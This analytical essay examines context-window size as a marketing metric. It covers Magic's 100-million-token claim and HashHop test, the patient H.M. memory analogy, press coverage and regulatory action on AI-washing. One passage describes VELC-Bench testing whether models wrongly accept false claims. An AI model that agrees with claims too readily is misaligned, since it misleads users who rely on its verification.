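Parameter counts had the best theory behind them, the scaling laws. Those laws contained one identifiable error, in how to balance model size against the amount of training text, and the Chinchilla experiment corrected it.

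Window size came with no such formula, only the argument that a model that can hold more text can learn more. *100M Token Context Windows*, published by the start-up Magic in August 2024, argued that AI models can learn in training or from their context, and that training had dominated only because contexts were short. That may prove right in the long run, but it assumes that a model learns from whatever it can hold, and the Kalamang experiments showed how much can go wrong between holding a text and learning from it.

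A benchmark score needs less argument than a window size, because the model has done the task. The doubts are about which version was tested and how the developer had prepared it. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on public practice puzzles, and Meta had tuned its Arena entry to please voters. These doubts are fairly easy to settle, since anyone with access to the released model can rerun the test. To challenge a claim about a window, someone first has to decide what the window should be good for and then build a test of that.

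### Why the window made a good headline

Context window size is a single number in a single unit, tokens, so a reader can rank models by it without knowing anything else about them. Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, described the competition of 2023 and 2024 as a war, the "Context Extension Campaigns", in which Anthropic "fired back" at OpenAI's 128,000 tokens with 200,000. Differences between tokenizers hardly matter when window sizes double every few months.

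Anyone can also check the number by pasting in a long document and seeing whether the software accepts it. Finding out whether the model can use the document is harder, though a crude test takes only a few minutes. Andrew Mayne, who worked on the launch of GPT-4 at OpenAI, describes one in *Context as an AI Lever*. He gave models very long lists and asked for one item deep inside, such as number 522. Some answers were close to the right item but not exact, as if the model had located it only roughly. Mayne concluded that such a model's real window was shorter than the advertised one.

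The window also grew when other improvements were hard to show. Gemini 1.5 Pro did roughly as well on standard tests as Google's largest existing model, but its window was about 30 times as long. OpenAI no longer disclosed parameter counts, the older comparison, for its newest models.

Finally, a token count can be converted into things people can picture. Magic described 100 million tokens as about 750 novels or 10 million lines of code. Coursera, which sells online courses, repeats the 750 novels in its guide to context windows, but later says that one million tokens is 10 to 15 novels, which would make 100 million tokens 1,000 to 1,500. The comparison doesn't need an exact count to make the reader imagine a machine that has read a library. But a person who had read 750 novels would have understood and remembered much of them, and the comparison implies, without showing it, that the model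 has too.

### The patient who could not form memories

The most developed version of the memory analogy is in Steven Johnson's *You Exist In The Long Context* (2024), which compares early language models to Henry Molaison, or patient H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Molaison's brain to treat his seizures. Molaison kept most of his old memories and could briefly follow a conversation, but he formed almost no lasting new memories. The psychologist Brenda Milner, who worked with him for years, said that each time she walked in it was as if they had never met.

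GPT-3 seemed much the same to Johnson. It had vast knowledge from training, but it lost track after about 1,500 words. He thinks the excitement over ChatGPT came more from a longer window, which let the software feed the model earlier turns of the conversation, than from any advance in general intelligence.

Johnson had a stake in this story, as he says in the essay. He was working with Google on NotebookLM, a research tool that answers questions from documents placed in the window of a Gemini model. As evidence, he describes giving Gemini the manuscript of his book *The Infernal Machine* before it came out and asking where he had hinted at a later event without revealing it. The model picked a passage about a suitcase and a ticking clock in a police basement and connected it to a bombing some 200 pages later. A search for matching words would not have found that link, and the manuscript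 could not have been in the training data. This is real evidence for the "use" step, but it is one author's report of one good answer, and the training data may have included other accounts of the bombing, which is a historical event.

Johnson's figures are weaker. He says that parameters took four years to grow a thousandfold, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, while windows took two, growing from about 2,000 tokens in 2022 to two million in 2024. But the 2,000-token window dates from GPT-3's release in May 2020, so both took four years, measured from release to release. GPT-4's size is also a rumour, as he notes. He says ChatGPT's first window was 8,000 tokens, four times GPT-3's, but IBM gives 4,096, which is only twice. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to hold conversations, which must account for some of its success.

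A more basic problem with the analogy is that Molaison's short-term memory was intact. He had lost the ability to turn it into lasting memory. A longer window corresponds to a longer short-term memory, so a model with a two-million-token window is like a Molaison who can follow a conversation for a week but remembers none of it afterward. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI counts short-term memory and the ability to form lasting memories as separate abilities.

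Johnson credits training, not window size, with a model's "general cognitive ability", and treats the window as something separate that was getting too little attention. Mayne similarly thinks that if two models are about equally smart and one has ten times the context, that one can do many more things. Both are describing a gain in usefulness, but a reader can easily take it for a gain in intelligence, particularly when the example is a man with a brain injury that the longer window seems to heal.

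### Laboratories, buyers and journalists

Laboratories had reason to lengthen context windows even if customers couldn't use the extra room. Mayne writes that some were "eager to brag" about windows that were not very usable. He recalls one laboratory loading *The Great Gatsby* and having the model write a new chapter, which proved little because the model had already learned the plot in training. For GPT-4's launch, he chose a Wikipedia entry that he believed was missing from the training data. A company with a short window also risked seeming behind its competitors. When Anthropic raised Claude Sonnet 4's window to a million tokens in 2025, Willison wrote that it was good to see the company "catching up".

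Corporate buyers often start from a specification sheet, where window size fits easily into a column. LLM Reference is a comparison site for teams choosing models. Its table of Magic's models, in *LTM*, lists only each model's name, release date and context length. The site's overview of the company, *Magic*, counts two "active models" as of 1 December 2026, although Magic has yet to put a model on sale. GoodFirms' *Magic*, a business directory entry, says that the 100-million-token window enables "the processing of extensive codebases", but Magic itself had said that its prototype was not yet good enough at writing code.

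Coursera makes the strongest claim. Its guide for people who want to use AI at work lists Magic's 100 million tokens beside Gemini's one million and Claude's 200,000, and concludes that windows of Magic's size would raise models' "reasoning ability by over 10 times". Nothing in the guide supports a link between window size and reasoning, and the multiple doesn't follow from the window sizes, since Magic's is 100 times Gemini's.

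Journalists can report a record on the day it is announced, but testing a model takes time and requires access to it. The Decoder's *LTM-2-mini sets new record for AI context processing* reported Magic's figure as a record although nobody outside the company could try the model. The outlet had quickly reported the failures of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, models that outsiders could test. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* put the window size in the headline and attributed the claims about the window's usefulness to Refiant.

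Some coverage was more careful. In May 2026 the start-up Subquadratic announced a model with a 12-million-token window and said it beat GPT-5.5 on the needle test with inputs of more than ten million tokens. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Subquadratic Claims 12M-Token Context Window*, a brief for businesses, pointed out that no independent evaluation existed and called that gap "the story".

### Magic and the hundred million tokens

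Magic is the clearest case of a window size being quoted in place of a product. Eric Steinberger started the company in 2022 to automate the software engineering needed to reach AGI, which he had decided was closer than he had thought. That account comes from *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, a podcast episode from Sequoia Capital, one of Magic's investors. The company's first model, in 2023, had a window of five million tokens. On 29 August 2024 it announced LTM-2-mini (LTM stands for "long-term memory"), with a window of 100 million.

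Magic calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would need 51 terabytes to store the key-value cache for a single input of that length, enough to fill 638 Nvidia H100 chips for each user. It said its own design needed a small fraction of one chip.

Magic also made a sound criticism of the needle test. A sentence about two people having coffee stands out in a novel about whales, so a model can learn to notice odd sentences and ignore the rest. The company's replacement, HashHop, leaves nothing to notice:

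1. Fill the prompt with pairs of random strings, such as "YOJVrdjK → WKPUyWON". Random letters can't be guessed or compressed, so the model has to store all of them.
2. Make some pairs link up, so that one string leads to a second, the second to a third, and so on, and shuffle the order.
3. Give the model the first string in a chain and ask for the others.

Magic trained its architecture on chains of linked strings and reported recall by context length. For chains of up to six links, the model made no mistakes up to 32 million tokens. It scored 95% at 50 million and between 85% and 95% at 100 million. When it had to jump two links without writing down the string in the middle, it scored 80% at 100 million, and it did worse with jumps of three or more.

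A high score on this test means that a system can store a lot and look it up exactly, which takes no understanding. *Reverse Engineering a $500M Mystery* (2026), an article on the AI site Hugging Face, describes a program of about 300 lines that treats each random string as a single token and looks up its partner. The program scored 100% at every length tried, up to ten million tokens. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which can hold a conversation and summarise a report, scored 77% at 100,000 tokens and 4% at a million. A reader suggested that an ordinary text search would probably work too, and the author agreed.

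The little program doesn't make Magic's result trivial, because fitting that much into so little memory is hard for a neural network. But HashHop tests only the "find" step, and only on random letters. The evidence for "use" was two demonstrations by a different prototype, which Magic described as several orders of magnitude smaller than leading models. The prototype built a calculator using an unfamiliar programming framework supplied in the prompt, and added a password-strength meter to an open-source project. The Hugging Face author produced similar demonstrations by having a small search model find the relevant code and pass it to a small code-writing model, so neither task seems to need a long window.

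In the same post, Magic announced $320 million in new investment from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and from Sequoia, Jane Street, Atlassian and others. That brought the 23-person company's total funding to $515 million, though GoodFirms puts it at about $465 million. Data Phoenix's *Magic announced a new funding round and a strategic partnership with Google* noted that Magic had no commercially viable product and had offered the 100-million-token model "as proof of progress". Investors see more of a company than the public does, and these may have been paying mainly for the team, but the public saw the context window.

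Magic said in that post that it was training a larger version. Two years later, Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) explained that the company's attempts in late 2024 to scale up a model designed for very long contexts "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways", and that the team went back to build a more stable foundation. The 2026 post still calls pretraining, reinforcement learning for agents and long context "sufficient" to build superhuman coding agents and automate AI research, and it ends by looking forward to a release.

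Magic also has a new headline number, for training efficiency. Magic says its training recipe is more than ten times as efficient as those of leading open models, and that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation. This is better evidence than the window size was, because it rests on loss measured at several model sizes on text kept out of training. Magic also reports that, after a short run of reinforcement learning, its model solved 72% of 400 unpublished competition mathematics problems, against 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Magic's post gives no score on any long-context test.

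### Testers, published curves and regulators

Outside testers have done the most to show that claims about context windows were exaggerated. Kamradt tested Claude 2.1 on its release day, and Chroma, though it sells a rival approach, showed in 2025 that a near-perfect needle score was a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Newer tests also catch models that agree too readily. *VELC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026), a test for the technology research firm AIMultiple, asks a model to verify 50 true and 50 false claims against a long text. It places material 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through the window. A good model scores at least 80% on both kinds of claim. Scoring them separately lets a buyer distinguish a model that accepts every claim from one that rejects every claim, since both would average 50%.

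Laboratories now publish some unfavorable findings themselves. Anthropic warns of "context rot" in its documentation, and OpenAI published its previous model's falling retrieval scores beside GPT-6 Astra's. But a company chooses which tests to report, and it has the most reason to publish one model's falling scores when it can show another model's scores staying flat.

Regulators have acted against exaggerated claims about AI, which lawyers call "AI-washing". The closest parallel to a misleading headline metric is the case of Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. According to the FTC, Workado had trained or adjusted the underlying model to classify only academic writing, but sold it for every kind. The FTC's order,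 made final in August, bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence.

Other cases are more about money than about the technology. In March 2026, Air AI settled charges that it had misled small businesses about earnings, refunds and the performance of its services. The FTC obtained an $18 million judgment but suspended most of it because the operators could not pay, leaving them owing $50,000.

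The FTC has also narrowed its aims. In December 2025 it set aside an order against the AI company Rytr, partly because it found the order unduly burdensome (Margaret Krawiec, *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*). Holland & Knight (2026) describes the result as a "dual approach," with fewer cases about what AI products can do and continued cases about false claims of what they can do.

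The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first such cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers that had advertised AI they did not have, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In August 2026 it settled with the start-up GenesisAI and its founder. SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) alleges that they raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people using revenue projections of up to $250 million, a valuation based on the founder's own estimate and a customer waitlist that did not exist. They neither admitted nor denied this account in court, and the founder agreed to pay about $109,000. By October the SEC was examining AI companies' disclosures more widely, as investors worried about a bubble (Prentice, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, 2026).

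None of these cases depended on a claim about a context window, and the Workado standard suggests why such a case would be hard to bring. A developer that says its model accepts ten million tokens can prove it with a single long input. The standard would instead apply to the announcement's next claim, that the model can reason over a vast codebase. A regulator would first have to define reasoning and decide how often the model must get it right.
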